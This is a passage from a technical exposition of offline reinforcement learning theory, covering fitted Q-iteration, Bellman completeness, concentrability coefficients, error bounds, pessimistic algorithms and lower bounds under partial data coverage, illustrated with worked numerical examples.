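To test the comparison, Munos and Szepesvári used a replacement problem whose only state variable, x, is a product's accumulated use, such as a car's mileage. At each step the owner can keep the product, which costs 4x in maintenance, or replace it for 30. Use then grows by a random amount that averages 2, starting from x or, after a replacement, from zero. The discount factor is 0.6. The exact solution is to replace the product once x exceeds 4.87. The optimal value falls from about −18.7 for a new product to −48.7 at that point and is constant beyond it. To keep the state space bounded, they replaced the product automatically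 whenever x went above 10. They sampled the states uniformly between 0 and 10 and fitted polynomials.

Their first experiment varied the polynomial degree up to 50, using 20 rounds and averaging over 100 runs. As the degree increased, the largest error in the value function first fell, because richer polynomials approximate the targets better, and then rose because of overfitting. The overfitting was weaker with more sampled states (N = 1,000 instead of 100) or more simulations (M = 100 instead of 10). Their bound predicts this pattern, since a polynomial class of degree l has pseudo-dimension l + 2. They plotted the error of the value function because the loss of the greedy policy vanished too quickly to be informative.

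The second experiment compared fresh and reused data for polynomials of degree 5, with N = 100, K = 10 and 50 runs of each variant. The fresh variant drew new states in every round and simulated each action 10 times per state. The reused variant drew states once and simulated each action 100 times, so both used 10,000 simulations per action in total. Reuse clearly reduced the variation between runs and hardly increased the average error. Both variants had a visible error near x = 4.87, where the slope of the optimal value function jumps from −4 to 0 and a polynomial fits poorly.

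The result supports reuse, but only part of it carries over to FQI. The variant that reused data had 100 different states instead of 1,000, and its advantage came from averaging ten times as many outcomes in each state. This averaging reduces the noise in the labels and shrinks their upward bias by a factor of about three. FQI's labels do not have this bias, and each of its tuples contains only one next state. For FQI, reuse instead gives every regression K times as many tuples. The test also covers only one problem with one state variable, and its discount factor of 0.6 leaves little time for errors to build up over rounds.

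## Bellman completeness

The error bounds for a single round assume that F contains Tf_{k−1}. Since f_{k−1} depends on the data and could be any member of F, the proofs require Bellman completeness, which means that F contains Tf for every f in F. Researchers still debate how reasonable this assumption is.

### What completeness requires beyond realizability

In supervised learning, the error from a misspecified class is limited by the class's distance from the true function, so a straight line fitted to slightly curved data is only slightly wrong. FQI has no such guarantee even if the class contains Q* (realizability), because the labels in round k have mean Tf_{k−1} rather than Q*, and the class may not contain a good approximation to Tf_{k−1}.

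The machine from the first section shows the consequence. Let F contain only Q* and the zero function, written 0, and suppose that unlimited data cover all four state-action pairs equally often. If FQI starts from 0, its first regression target is T0, the immediate reward, which is 1 for running a good machine, 0.3 for running a worn one and 0 for repairs. The mean squared distance from these rewards is 0.27 for the zero function and 0.45 for Q*. The regression therefore picks 0, and every later round repeats the first, so FQI returns 0 however many rounds it runs. Supervised regression on labels with mean Q* would have picked Q*.

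Munos and Szepesvári measure how far a class is from completeness by its inherent Bellman error,

max over f in F of min over g in F of ‖g − Tf‖_μ.

In the example, this is the distance from T0 to 0, which is √0.27 ≈ 0.52, or about a quarter of Vmax, although the distance from Q* to F is zero. Regression theory usually measures how well a class approximates a fixed set of functions, such as all functions of a given smoothness. Here the functions to approximate are the images Tf of the functions f in F, so they change with F.

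For a finite class, completeness implies realizability, as Chen and Jiang point out. If we apply T repeatedly to some f in F, every result stays in F, and each application multiplies the distance to Q* by at most γ. Since F has only finitely many functions, the sequence must reach Q*.

### Divergence with two states

FQI's estimates can also move away from Q*. In *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (1996), Tsitsiklis and Van Roy describe a process with two states and no choice of actions. The first state leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero, so the true value of both states is zero. For each number w, the function class contains the function with value w in the first state and 2w in the second, so it contains Q* at w = 0.

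Since both states lead to the second, whose current estimate is 2w, every label is 2γw. If the data contain both states equally often, the next weight u minimizes

(u − 2γw)² + (2u − 2γw)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5u = 6γw, so each round multiplies w by 6γ/5. When γ exceeds 5/6, the iterates diverge unless w starts at 0. At γ = 0.9 the factor is 1.08, and 100 rounds multiply the error by about 2,200.

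Sampling error does not cause this failure to converge. The labels have no noise, every regression is solved exactly, and the data cover both states well enough that the concentrability coefficient C is at most 2. In an example Dimitri Bertsekas found in 1994, the weights converge to a poor estimate, but here they do not converge.

For example, take w = 1 and γ = 0.9. The label is 1.8 in both states, but the only constant function in the class is zero, so no function in the class fits both labels. The best fit is 1.08 in the first state and 2.16 in the second. The error in the first state doesn't affect later labels, because no transition leads there. But the next round's labels all depend on the estimate for the second state, which has risen from 2 to 2.16, whereas exact value iteration would have lowered it to 1.8.

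As van der Laan and Kallus (2025) explain in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, the Bellman operator shrinks distances in the maximum norm, while a least-squares fit to a linear class never increases them in the root-mean-square norm under μ. The fit can increase distances in the maximum norm, so the two steps together may expand the error. Under completeness, an exact fit returns Tf itself, so the contraction is preserved.

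Restricting the values to a bounded range, as the theorems do, prevents divergence but does not remove the error. If w must lie between 0 and 1, FQI started at w = 0.01 reaches w = 1, the worst function in the class, after 60 rounds and stays there. The inherent Bellman error of this bounded class is 0.58. Without a limit on w, the inherent Bellman error is infinite, so the bound of Munos and Szepesvári is consistent with divergence.

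Completeness is sufficient for stability but not necessary. At γ = 0.5, each round multiplies w by 0.6, so FQI converges to the right answer with the same incomplete class. *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (2022) also contains problems where fitted iteration for a fixed policy is stable without completeness.

### Why a larger class can be worse

When a supervised learner underfits, enlarging its function class at worst increases the amount of data it needs. Adding functions to F preserves realizability but can destroy completeness, because F must then also contain the images of the new functions under the Bellman operator.

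Enlarging a function class can destroy completeness or restore it. In the two-state process, the class that contains only the zero function is complete, since T0 = 0. The larger class of all multiples of (1, 2) is not complete. Adding a constant feature gives all functions on the two states, and this class is complete. For the machine, {Q*} is complete, but {Q*, 0} is not. Li remarks that a single extra function can destroy completeness even though one would not expect it to make learning much harder.

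Completing the machine's class by hand would require adding T0, then T applied to T0, and so on through an infinite sequence that approaches Q* without reaching it. An approximate repair is possible if the unknown environment is one of a finite set of candidates. Jiang and Xie describe a construction that adds to F the image of every member under every candidate's Bellman operator, and repeats this j times. The resulting class contains every composition of j such operators applied to a member of the original F. Applying one more operator gives a composition of j+1 operators. Dropping the innermost operator changes that function by at most γʲVmax and leaves a function in the class.

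With γ = 0.9, 22 repetitions bring the inherent Bellman error below a tenth of Vmax. Each repetition adds at most ln(M + 1) to ln|F|, where M is the number of candidate environments. For a million candidate environments and a million initial functions, ln|F| grows from 14 to about 318, and the data requirement grows roughly twentyfold.

In practice nobody has such a list, and a practitioner who gets poor results from FQI cannot tell whether to enlarge or shrink the function class. Jiang and Xie give this as one reason model selection is hard in offline reinforcement learning.

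### When completeness holds

The simplest complete class is the set of all functions on a small state space, but its capacity grows with the number of state-action pairs.

Grouping states can reduce that requirement. Let F contain all functions that, for each action, take the same value at every state in a group. Chen and Jiang prove that F is complete if and only if the grouping is a bisimulation, meaning that any two states in a group have, for each action, the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group. For f in F, the next state affects Tf only through its group, so these conditions make Tf constant on groups too. Conversely, suppose F is complete. T0 is the reward, so rewards must be equal within groups. If f equals Vmax on one group and zero elsewhere, Tf is the reward plus γVmax times the probability of entering that group, so these probabilities must also be equal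 within groups.

If the machine's log also records the weather, and the weather affects neither rewards nor wear, then grouping the states into good and worn is a bisimulation, no matter how many kinds of weather there are. FQI with functions that are constant on each group is the same as value iteration in a model of the groups estimated from the data.

A linear Markov decision process allows a more flexible class. Its transition probabilities and rewards have the form

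P(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)·ψ(s') and R(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ

for a known list of d features φ(s,a). Substituting these into the Bellman operator gives

Tf(s,a) = φ(s,a) · (θ + γ · sum over s' of ψ(s') · max over a' of f(s',a')).

The bracket is a single vector of d weights, so Tf is linear in the features for every function f, even one outside F. This holds for a state space of any size. The analysis must still bound the norm of the new weight vector, which can grow after an update.

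Conversely, if T maps every function to a linear one, the process must be a linear Markov decision process with those features. Completeness is weaker, because it constrains only the images of linear functions. Yang and Wang claimed in 2019 that completeness of a linear class implies the linear structure, and Zanette corrected this in 2020. A counterexample is a process with arbitrarily complicated transitions and no rewards. Putting all its states into one group is a bisimulation, and the resulting class, which has one weight per action, is complete.

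A second family, linear-quadratic regulators, comes from control engineering. In these problems, the next state is a linear function of the state and action plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. Minimizing a convex quadratic over the actions gives a quadratic function of the state, and the expected value of that function at the next state is quadratic in the current state and action. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) includes a proof that both linear Markov decision processes and these regulators satisfy linear completeness.

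Under linear completeness, f_k − Tf_{k−1} is linear in the features, so if it is zero on state-action pairs whose feature vectors span the feature space, it is zero everywhere. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) uses this linearity to analyse FQI as one component of a learner that explores.

A related assumption is that every policy's Q-function is linear in the features. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), neither this assumption nor linear completeness implies the other. In the two-state process, for example, the only policy's Q-function is in the class, but completeness fails. Some offline algorithms require F to be closed under each policy's Bellman operator, which *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes is strictly stronger than linear completeness.

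Completeness can also hold approximately, without special structure, if the process is smooth. Munos and Szepesvári assume that a small change in the state x changes the rewards and the transition probabilities only a little:

|r(x,a) − r(x',a)| ≤ L_r·|x − x'|^α and ‖P(·|x,a) − P(·|x',a)‖ ≤ L_P·|x − x'|^α,

where the second distance adds up the absolute differences in probability. Then for any function V bounded by Vmax, however jagged, TV changes by at most (L_r + γVmaxL_P)·|x − x'|^α between two states. The expectation over the next state smooths V out. All the images therefore lie in one fixed set of smooth functions, and any sequence of classes that approximates smooth functions ever better, such as polynomials of increasing degree, has an inherent Bellman error that shrinks to zero.

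Munos and Szepesvári conclude that fitted value iteration is consistent for such processes, meaning that its loss tends to zero as the data grow. This holds if the pseudo-dimension of the function class grows more slowly than the sample size and the data cover the states that policies reach. The learner does not need to know L_r, L_P or α. The functions must stay bounded, so they are clipped at Vmax in the proof, but minimizing the squared error over clipped functions is computationally hard.

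The smoothness condition rules out most deterministic processes, because distributions that put all their probability on two different next states don't overlap, however close the states are. The required class can also be very large. Suppose the state is a point in a unit cube, L_P = α = 1 with distance measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, and the rewards contribute nothing to the slope. Functions that are constant on cells of side 0.2 then approximate every Bellman image to within a tenth of Vmax, which takes 5 cells in one dimension and about 9.8 million in ten.

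### Testing, learning and weakening the assumption

The main objection to completeness is that nobody can verify it from logged data. It requires Tf to lie in F for every f in F, and T depends on the unknown transition probabilities. The smallest squared error in a regression does not measure how far Tf is from F, because it also includes the label noise, whose variance is unknown and depends on f.

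We can still partly test completeness by fitting a much richer class to the labels of round k and comparing its squared error with that of f_k on held-out tuples. The label noise cancels in this comparison, so apart from sampling error the advantage of the richer fit is at most ‖f_k − Tf_{k−1}‖²_μ. A large advantage that persists as the data grow therefore shows that completeness is violated. In the first round of the two-state example, with w = 1 and γ = 0.9, f_k has a mean squared error of 0.32 and a richer class has zero error.

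A small advantage proves much less, because the richer class may miss Tf_{k−1} too, and the test covers only the functions that FQI visited and the states in the data. For kernel methods without completeness, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pairs of value functions that agree on all observed data and differ elsewhere. The proposed remedies are a simulator that can be queried in any state, a verified bound on the Bellman residual, or some other additional structure.

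Theorists reply that FQI needs some condition of this kind. The known lower bounds, which a later section covers, show that realizability and data coverage together are not enough. But the extra structure need not be completeness, as van der Laan and Kallus point out. Lee and Ryu, who call completeness "seemingly strong," therefore overstate the case when they defend it as fundamental, citing a proof that learning with a polynomial amount of data is impossible without it.

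One alternative is to learn features that make the class nearly complete. *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations* (2024) uses a method called KROPE, which trains features so that state-action pairs with similar rewards and similar futures get similar representations. The paper measures completeness with a loss that is zero when the features are complete. KROPE's features are approximately complete even though its training does not optimize this loss. A competing method that optimizes completeness, but also rewards features that cover many directions, produces less complete features.

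Van der Laan and Kallus change the regression instead of the class. They study fitted Q-evaluation, the version of FQI for a fixed policy π, and weight each tuple by how much more often π visits its state-action pair than the data do. Let d be the discounted distribution of pairs that π visits when it starts from the states in the data, with discount β. It satisfies

d = (1−β) · (starting distribution) + β · (d after one more step of π).

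The distribution one step after d is therefore at most d/β at every pair. It follows that taking the expectation of a function h at the next step gives a function whose norm under d is at most ‖h‖_d/√β. The Bellman operator of π multiplies this by γ, so it shrinks distances by the factor γ/√β, which is below 1 if β > γ². The weighted least-squares fit uses the same norm and cannot increase distances if F is closed and convex, so every round is a contraction. With unlimited data, the final error is at most

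(distance from the policy's Q-function to F) / (1 − γ/√β).

The class again costs only its distance to the truth, times a constant. For β = γ = 0.9 the constant is 19.5.

The weighting makes the iteration converge in the two-state example, which has only one policy, so evaluation and optimization are the same problem. At β = γ = 0.9, the first state gets weight 0.1 and the second 1.9. Each round multiplies w by 0.91 instead of 1.08, so 100 rounds shrink the error by a factor of about ten thousand.

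The method needs data that cover the states and actions the policy visits, and the learner has to estimate the weights. Errors in the weights do no harm if completeness holds exactly, and they have only a second-order effect if F contains the policy's Q-function but is not complete. The convexity condition excludes ordinary neural networks of fixed width.

When the goal is to find the best policy, the right weights depend on a policy that changes in every round. *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025), by the same two authors, replaces the maximum in the labels with a smooth version whose sharpness depends on a temperature. At a high temperature, changes in f barely affect the policy, so each round resembles evaluating a fixed policy, and the weighted update contracts from any starting point. At a low temperature, it contracts only near the solution. The algorithm therefore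 starts at a high temperature, lowers it gradually and re-estimates the weights at each temperature. Exact convergence requires F to contain the optimal function of the smoothed problem at the final temperature. Reaching Q* also requires a final phase of ordinary FQI, with weights re-estimated in every round, and the assumption that near-ties for the best action are rare.

Another option is to correct a finished estimate, as in *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (Morimura, 2026). The method starts with any predictor of a policy's values and uses a small sample collected by that policy to train a model of the predictor's error. It then groups states by predicted error and uses the large log to compute one correction per group. Averaging within groups preserves the Bellman operator's contraction in the maximum norm, so the correction step converges without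 assuming completeness or realizability.

If the error model learns from single transitions, however, the accuracy bound again contains an inherent Bellman error, now for the class of all functions of the predicted error. This error is multiplied by the largest predicted error and by γ/(1−γ)², which is 9,900 at γ = 0.99. The term vanishes only if the current state's predicted error determines the distribution of the next state's predicted error, which resembles the transition condition for a bisimulation. Training on complete observed returns removes the term but requires episodes recorded to the end. Morimura's experiments used single transitions, and the correction still reduced the predictor's error on a synthetic problem, a customer management simulator and three continuous-control tasks.

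## Data coverage and the full error bound

The error bound for each round of FQI limits only the average error under the data distribution μ. Bounding the final policy's loss requires converting errors under μ into errors under the distributions that policies produce, then adding up the errors from all rounds.

### The concentrability coefficient

Chen and Jiang call a distribution over state-action pairs admissible if some policy produces it after some number of steps. The policy may be random and may change its rule from step to step. The concentrability coefficient C is the smallest number for which ν(s,a) ≤ C·μ(s,a) holds for every admissible ν and every pair (s,a). For any function h, this gives

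‖h‖²_ν = Σ ν(s,a)·h(s,a)² ≤ C · Σ μ(s,a)·h(s,a)² = C·‖h‖²_μ.

The mean squared error under any policy's distribution is therefore at most C times the mean squared error under μ, and the root-mean-square error is at most √C times its value under μ.

Suppose the machine from the first section starts in good condition and the log contains all four state-action pairs equally often. Then C is 4, because a policy that runs the good machine puts all its probability on a pair that makes up a quarter of the data. Suppose instead that the log comes from an operator who has long repaired the machine on a random 5% of days, whatever its condition. The machine is then worn on 90% of days, and only one tuple in 210 records the repair of a good machine. A policy that always repairs puts all its probability on that pair, so C is 210, even though no sensible policy would repair a good machine.

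### From one round to the final policy

The proof has three steps. Chen and Jiang give it in full, and Krishnamurthy gives a shorter version.

The first step expresses the loss of a policy π through Q*. By the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford proved in 2002, the loss is the discounted sum over time of

V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s)),

averaged over the states s that π visits at each time, where V*(s) is the largest value of Q*(s,a) over the actions. For example, a policy that always runs the worn machine gives up 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 at every step, and 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.2, which is its loss from the worn state.

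Now let π be the greedy policy of some f and π* an optimal policy. Since π chooses the action with the largest f, f(s,π(s)) is at least f(s,π*(s)), and adding the difference gives

V*(s) − Q*(s,π(s)) ≤ [Q*(s,π*(s)) − f(s,π*(s))] + [f(s,π(s)) − Q*(s,π(s))].

Both brackets are errors of f at state-action pairs that some policy reaches. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), so the loss is at most 2/(1−γ) times the largest root-mean-square error ‖f − Q*‖_ν over all admissible distributions ν.

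The second step bounds this error from round to round. For any admissible ν, the triangle inequality and Q* = TQ* give

‖f_k − Q*‖_ν ≤ ‖f_k − Tf_{k−1}‖_ν + ‖Tf_{k−1} − TQ*‖_ν ≤ √C·‖f_k − Tf_{k−1}‖_μ + γ·‖f_{k−1} − Q*‖_ν'.

The first term on the right is the regression error of round k, converted by C. In the second term, ν' is the distribution one step after ν, for a policy that picks the action where the larger of f_{k−1} and Q* is greatest. The proof uses this policy because the maxima of f_{k−1} and Q* differ by no more than the two functions do at that action. This step is why C has to cover policies that change from step to step.

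The third step repeats the inequality for all K rounds. If every round has a regression error of at most e, the errors form a geometric sum:

‖f_K − Q*‖_ν ≤ √C·e·(1 + γ + … + γ^(K−1)) + γᴷVmax ≤ √C·e/(1−γ) + γᴷVmax.

The uniform convergence bound over pairs of functions gives e² = (32/3)·Vmax²·ln(|F|²/δ)/n for all rounds at once. Substituting this into the first step, and leaving out a constant of about 9, shows that the loss of FQI's policy is with probability at least 1−δ at most of order

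Vmax/(1−γ)² · sqrt(C·ln(|F|/δ)/n) + 2γᴷ·Vmax/(1−γ).

With K large enough to make the second term negligible, this is Chen and Jiang's theorem of 2019, n = C·ln(|F|/δ)/(ε²(1−γ)⁴).

### What each factor costs

The table calculates this number for C = 10, a million functions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ignoring constants. Each row multiplies the row above by one more factor.

| Factor | Origin | Tuples at γ = 0.9 | Tuples at γ = 0.99 |
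|---|---|---|---|
| ln(\|F\|/δ)/ε² | uniform convergence | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| C | difference between μ and the policies' distributions | 17,000 | 17,000 |
| 1/(1−γ)² | errors adding up over rounds | 1.7 million | 170 million |
| 1/(1−γ)² | losses adding up over the policy's steps | 170 million | 1.7 trillion |

Only the first row of the table applies to plain regression, where γ = 0 and C = 1. That row is the only one that comes from uniform convergence, so a sharper concentration inequality could improve no other row. Including the constants from the proof would raise the last row by a further factor of about 78, to 13 billion tuples at γ = 0.9.

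The table measures the loss as a fraction of Vmax. If ε were instead an absolute amount of reward, the regression analysis would add another factor of 1/(1−γ)² to the requirement, because the labels range up to Vmax.

### Reducing the horizon factor

The last row of the table is avoidable. It arises because the returned policy is greedy with respect to f_K at every step, but f_K estimates the return of a plan that is greedy with respect to f_K at the first step, f_{K−1} at the second, and so on. An identity in Jiang and Xie's survey gives the exact error of f_K as an estimate of that plan's return over K steps as the sum over t of γᵗ times the average of f_{K−t} − Tf_{K−t−1} over the pairs that the plan visits at step t. Each regression error therefore counts once, and the sum is at most √C·e/(1−γ).

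Applying the same identity to an optimal policy shows that f_K underestimates the optimal return over K steps by no more than √C·e/(1−γ). The plan's loss is therefore at most 2√C·e/(1−γ) + γᴷVmax. By this bound, a user of FQI who stores all K functions and plays them in reverse order needs about 1.7 million tuples at γ = 0.9 and 170 million at γ = 0.99.

Changing the algorithm has the same effect. Bellman residual minimization looks for a single f in F that is close to its own image Tf. To remove the label noise that misleads a direct search for such an f, the algorithm estimates the noise by fitting the same labels with a second class G and subtracts it:

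(error of f on the labels r + γ·max f) − (smallest error of any g in G on the same labels).

The estimate is accurate if G contains Tf for every f in F, which is Bellman completeness when G = F. According to Krishnamurthy, Xie and Jiang showed in 2020 that algorithms of this type avoid the factor 1/(1−γ)². The loss of the greedy policy of f is at most 1/(1−γ) times the sum of the average of Tf − f over the pairs an optimal policy visits and the average of f − Tf over the pairs the greedy policy visits. A small residual therefore directly implies a small loss, with no recursion over rounds.

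This method is harder to compute than FQI, which solves a sequence of ordinary regressions. It has to minimize over f and maximize over g at the same time, which may be intractable for neural networks. Chen and Jiang prove that if FQI converges, its limit also solves the minimax problem with G = F.

### When completeness holds only approximately

If F is not complete, every round adds an error that more data cannot remove, and this error propagates in the same way as the sampling error. Munos and Szepesvári proved in 2008 that with enough samples the loss of fitted value iteration is at most

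2γ/(1−γ)² · C^(1/p) · (inherent Bellman error) + ε,

where p is the power that the regression minimizes, so p = 2 for least squares. Chen and Jiang's version for FQI has the same form with 2 in place of 2γ.

With C = 10 and p = 2, the factor in front of the inherent Bellman error is 569 at γ = 0.9 and about 63,000 at γ = 0.99. To keep this term below a tenth of Vmax at γ = 0.9, the function class must match every Bellman image to within about 0.02% of Vmax on average. In a regression with squared loss, the corresponding factor is 1.

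A larger p reduces the influence of C. For C = 10, C^(1/p) is 10 at p = 1, 3.2 at p = 2 and 1.26 at p = 10. As p grows, the bound approaches the classical one in the maximum norm, where C no longer appears. But a larger p also gives more weight to errors that are rare under μ, and the number of sampled states in the analysis grows like ε^(−2p), so a large p is rarely practical.

The condition on C in this bound is also weaker than Chen and Jiang's. Munos and Szepesvári let c(m) be the largest ratio to μ after exactly m steps, and average these ratios with weights (1−γ)²·m·γ^(m−1), which sum to 1. At γ = 0.9, the average is finite as long as c(m) grows by less than 11% per step. If c(m) grows by 5% per step, the average is 3.5, while the maximum over all steps is infinite. They connect this condition to the stability of the system, because in an unstable system, policies can concentrate the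 state more and more sharply.

They also consider a stricter condition, under which the probability of moving from any state, under any action, into a given set of states is at most C times the probability μ assigns to that set. C is smaller for noisier processes. The condition gives a guarantee from every starting state, but it rules out deterministic transitions in continuous state spaces.

### Environments that no data set can cover

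C can be large even when the data are collected carefully. Chen and Jiang show this with a tree like the one Krishnamurthy and colleagues used for their 2016 lower bound, with |A| actions in each state and a depth of H = 1/(1−γ). The transitions are deterministic and the same in every version of the problem. Every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except one whose probability is 1/2 + ε. The position of this leaf is the only unknown.

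By that lower bound, even a learner that chooses every action itself needs on the order of |A|^H·ln(1/δ)/ε² samples to find the leaf. Since the transitions are known, such a learner could generate data from any distribution μ and run any offline algorithm on them. The lower bound therefore also applies to offline learning, however favourable μ is.

The function classes are too small to explain the difficulty. F contains the Q* of every version of the tree, so ln|F| is H·ln|A|, and the second class G contains all the Bellman images with ln|G| at most 2H·ln|A|. With two actions and γ = 0.99, ln|F| is 69. If C were 10, the theorem's formula would give about 7 × 10¹² tuples, far fewer than the tree's 2^100 (about 10³⁰) leaves. The theorem still holds because C is at least 2^100 for every μ, since some leaf must receive at most a fraction 2^-100 of the data and some policy reaches that leaf with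 certainty.

A small C is therefore also an assumption about the environment. It can hold in large environments whose observed states are generated from a few hidden ones. Suppose an agent moves on a 25-cell grid and sees a camera image drawn at random from a distribution that depends on its cell. The number of possible images is practically unlimited, but Chen and Jiang prove that some data distribution has C at most the number of cells times the number of actions, which is 100 with four actions.

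Each policy's distribution over images is a mixture of the 25 cells' image distributions, so the policies' distributions all lie in a space of at most 25 dimensions. The proof uses the 25 policies whose distributions span the largest volume. Any other policy's distribution is a combination of these with coefficients between −1 and 1, since otherwise replacing one of the 25 with it would increase the volume. An image's probability under any policy is therefore at most the sum of its probabilities under the 25 chosen policies, which is 25 times their average. Choosing actions at random when collecting the data adds the factor of 4.

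A similar argument bounds C by |A|·d for linear Markov decision processes with d features. These results show that data with good coverage exist, but a given log may be very different.

For linear function classes, the data need to cover only the directions of the features. Suppose F is linear in ten features and complete, so the errors f_k − Tf_{k−1} are linear too. Suppose also that no feature vector is longer than 1, and that the log contains just ten state-action pairs, equally often, whose feature vectors are the ten unit vectors. Then the mean squared error under any policy is at most 10 times the mean squared error on the log. In this example, the ordinary C is infinite if more than ten pairs are reachable. Krishnamurthy points out that the proof uses coverage only to convert the error from μ to ν, so the smaller number can replace C.

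### Covering only a good policy

FQI's guarantee requires data on every policy because the algorithm may choose actions that have almost no data. Suppose a problem has a single decision and eleven actions. The log contains 1,000 uses of a good action, which pays 1 with probability 0.7, and two uses of each of ten poor actions, which pay 1 with probability 0.5. With 94% probability, at least one poor action paid out both times and has an estimated value of 1. A learner that picks the highest estimate then chooses a poor action, despite having plenty of data on the good one.

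Pessimism fixes this problem by ranking actions by a lower confidence bound on their value. Hoeffding's inequality, with a union bound over the eleven actions and δ = 0.05, gives a lower bound of about 0.65 for the good action. For a poor action that gave a reward twice, the bound is below zero, so the learner chooses the good one.

In general, the chosen action's true value is at least its lower bound, which is at least the best action's lower bound. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best action's true value and its lower bound. This bound does not depend on the uncertainty about any other action.

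In 2021, Xie, Cheng and colleagues, in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended this idea to sequential decisions and general function classes. For each policy π in a class Π, their algorithm does the following:

1. It computes for every f in F the squared error against the labels r + γ·f(s',π(s')), minus the smallest error of any function in F on the same labels.
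2. It keeps the functions for which this difference is below a threshold of order Vmax²·ln(|F||Π|/δ)/n. With high probability, the true Q-function of π is among them.
3. It takes the lowest value that any remaining function gives to π in the starting state.

It then returns the policy with the highest such value. Earlier methods subtracted a penalty at each poorly covered state-action pair, which can be far too cautious when the penalties add up along a trajectory. This method applies pessimism only once, at the starting state.

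For every policy π in Π, the loss relative to π is at most of order

Vmax/(1−γ) · sqrt(C_π·ln(|F||Π|/δ)/n),

where C_π measures only how well the data cover π. In the log of the operator who repairs 5% of the time, C is 210, but the optimal policy runs good machines and repairs worn ones, and for this policy the coefficient is at most 11. If the log comes from a single policy in Π, the coefficient for that policy is 1, so the algorithm never does much worse than the policy that collected the data. When the data cover only part of what π does, the bound splits into a statistical term for the covered part and a term for how much the remaining functions disagree about the rest. The algorithm doesn't need to know where to draw the line.

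Unlike FQI's theorem, this theorem requires F to contain the Q-function of every policy in Π, not just Q*. Jiang and Xie show that completeness under a fixed policy's Bellman operator is necessary only for the comparison policy.

The algorithm as stated has to go through all policies one by one. A more practical version starts from a random policy, then repeatedly computes the most pessimistic remaining function for the current policy and shifts probability towards actions with high values under that function. It returns one of these policies at random, and its guarantee is slightly weaker.

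### When covering the optimal policy is not enough

Many practical algorithms learn Q* directly, such as conservative Q-learning (CQL), which penalizes high values on actions that are rare in the data. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (February 2026), Liu, Snyder and Wei proved that these methods need more than the natural assumptions that F contains Q*, F is complete, and the data cover an optimal policy.

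Their counterexample takes three decisions:

- In the starting state, the agent chooses between actions u and v. One of them pays 1 with probability 1/2, and the other with the slightly higher probability 1/2 + Δ.
- The better action leads to a random state in a large group B, and the other to a random state in a large group A. Nothing in the states reveals their group. Each has a single action, which leads from group A to a state s_A and from group B to a state s_B.
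- In s_B, action z pays 1. In s_A, z pays nothing, and of the other two actions, x and y, one pays 1 and the other costs 2.

The log contains u and v equally often and always has z at the end. The optimal policy takes the better first action and then z, so the log covers it with a coefficient of at most 2. F is complete and contains only four functions, one for each combination of the better first action and the good action in s_A.

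An agent that knew the good action in s_A could collect 1 there too, so Q* gives every state in both groups the value 1, and u and v differ by only Δ. But the log contains no uses of x and y, so the learner cannot tell which of them is good, and its safest choice is z. It then loses a full unit of reward whenever it reaches s_A. If it guesses between u and v, it loses about 1/2 on average, even though it knows Q* to within Δ at every pair in the log.

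The learner can identify the better first action in two ways. It can compare the rewards of u and v, which takes about 1/Δ² samples. Or it can find a state that appears in two tuples, one where it follows u or v and another where it leads to s_A or s_B. With |S| states, finding such a state becomes likely only after about √|S| samples, as in the birthday problem. With Δ = 0.001 and a trillion states, both ways take on the order of a million samples. In general, the number of samples required is at least proportional to min(√|S|, 1/Δ²)/ε, which grows without limit as Δ shrinks and |S| grows.

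Recording whole trajectories would reveal the group directly in this small example, but a longer version with a horizon of H steps stays hard even with such data. The minimum then also includes the term 2^H.

The pessimistic guarantee of Xie and colleagues does not contradict this, because its assumption fails here. A policy that always ends with z has value 0 in group A and 1 in group B, so its Q-function separates the groups. None of the four functions in F separates them.

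Liu and colleagues trace the difficulty to how a learner chooses actions after estimation. Suppose the data leave two functions possible in some state. One gives action x the value 1 and y the value 0, and the other gives x the value 0.49 and y the value 0.51. Some existing methods select the function whose best value is lowest, which is the second, and so choose y. If the first function is correct, they lose 1, whereas choosing x would lose at most 0.02. The algorithm Liu and colleagues propose instead searches for a policy that does well in every environment whose Q* remains possible, and gives less weight to environments whose optimal policy the data cover badly.

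They prove that learning becomes possible again under any one of three further conditions on the decision:

- A value gap, meaning that in every state the best action is better than the second best by at least some fixed amount. Their algorithm does not need to know the amount, whereas an earlier one had to know it or collect new data.
- A curved decision boundary, which suits continuous actions. The value must fall at some minimum rate as the action moves away from the best one.
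- Regularization, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy departs from a given reference policy. Small errors in Q* then change the policy only a little.

With regularization, the data requirement grows like 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in earlier work, but the loss now includes the penalty. The constants are also very large. For a horizon of 10 steps and a penalty of weight 1 on the relative entropy between the two policies, the factor multiplying the estimation error exceeds 120,000, and it grows as the penalty gets weaker.

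Each of the three conditions also suffices without completeness if the learner has a function class that contains the ratio between the optimal policy's distribution and μ. The same paper gives the first bound on CQL's data requirement that applies beyond small state spaces, under regularization and completeness.

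## Learning when the class contains only the optimal Q-function

In supervised regression, least squares with enough data finds the true function wherever the data reach, as long as the class contains it. FQI's guarantees also require Bellman completeness, and theorists spent years studying whether any algorithm can do without it. The obvious candidate skips FQI's rounds and searches a class containing Q* for the function with the smallest Bellman residual, f − Tf, because Q* is the only function whose residual is zero everywhere.

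### Why the squared residual misleads

Label noise can make this search miss Q*, as the machine example showed in the first section. Chen and Jiang work out how large the distortion is. Let V(s') be the maximum of f(s',a') over the actions. For deterministic rewards, the expected value of (f(s,a) − r − γ·V(s'))² is

‖f − Tf‖²_μ + γ² · E[Var V(s')].

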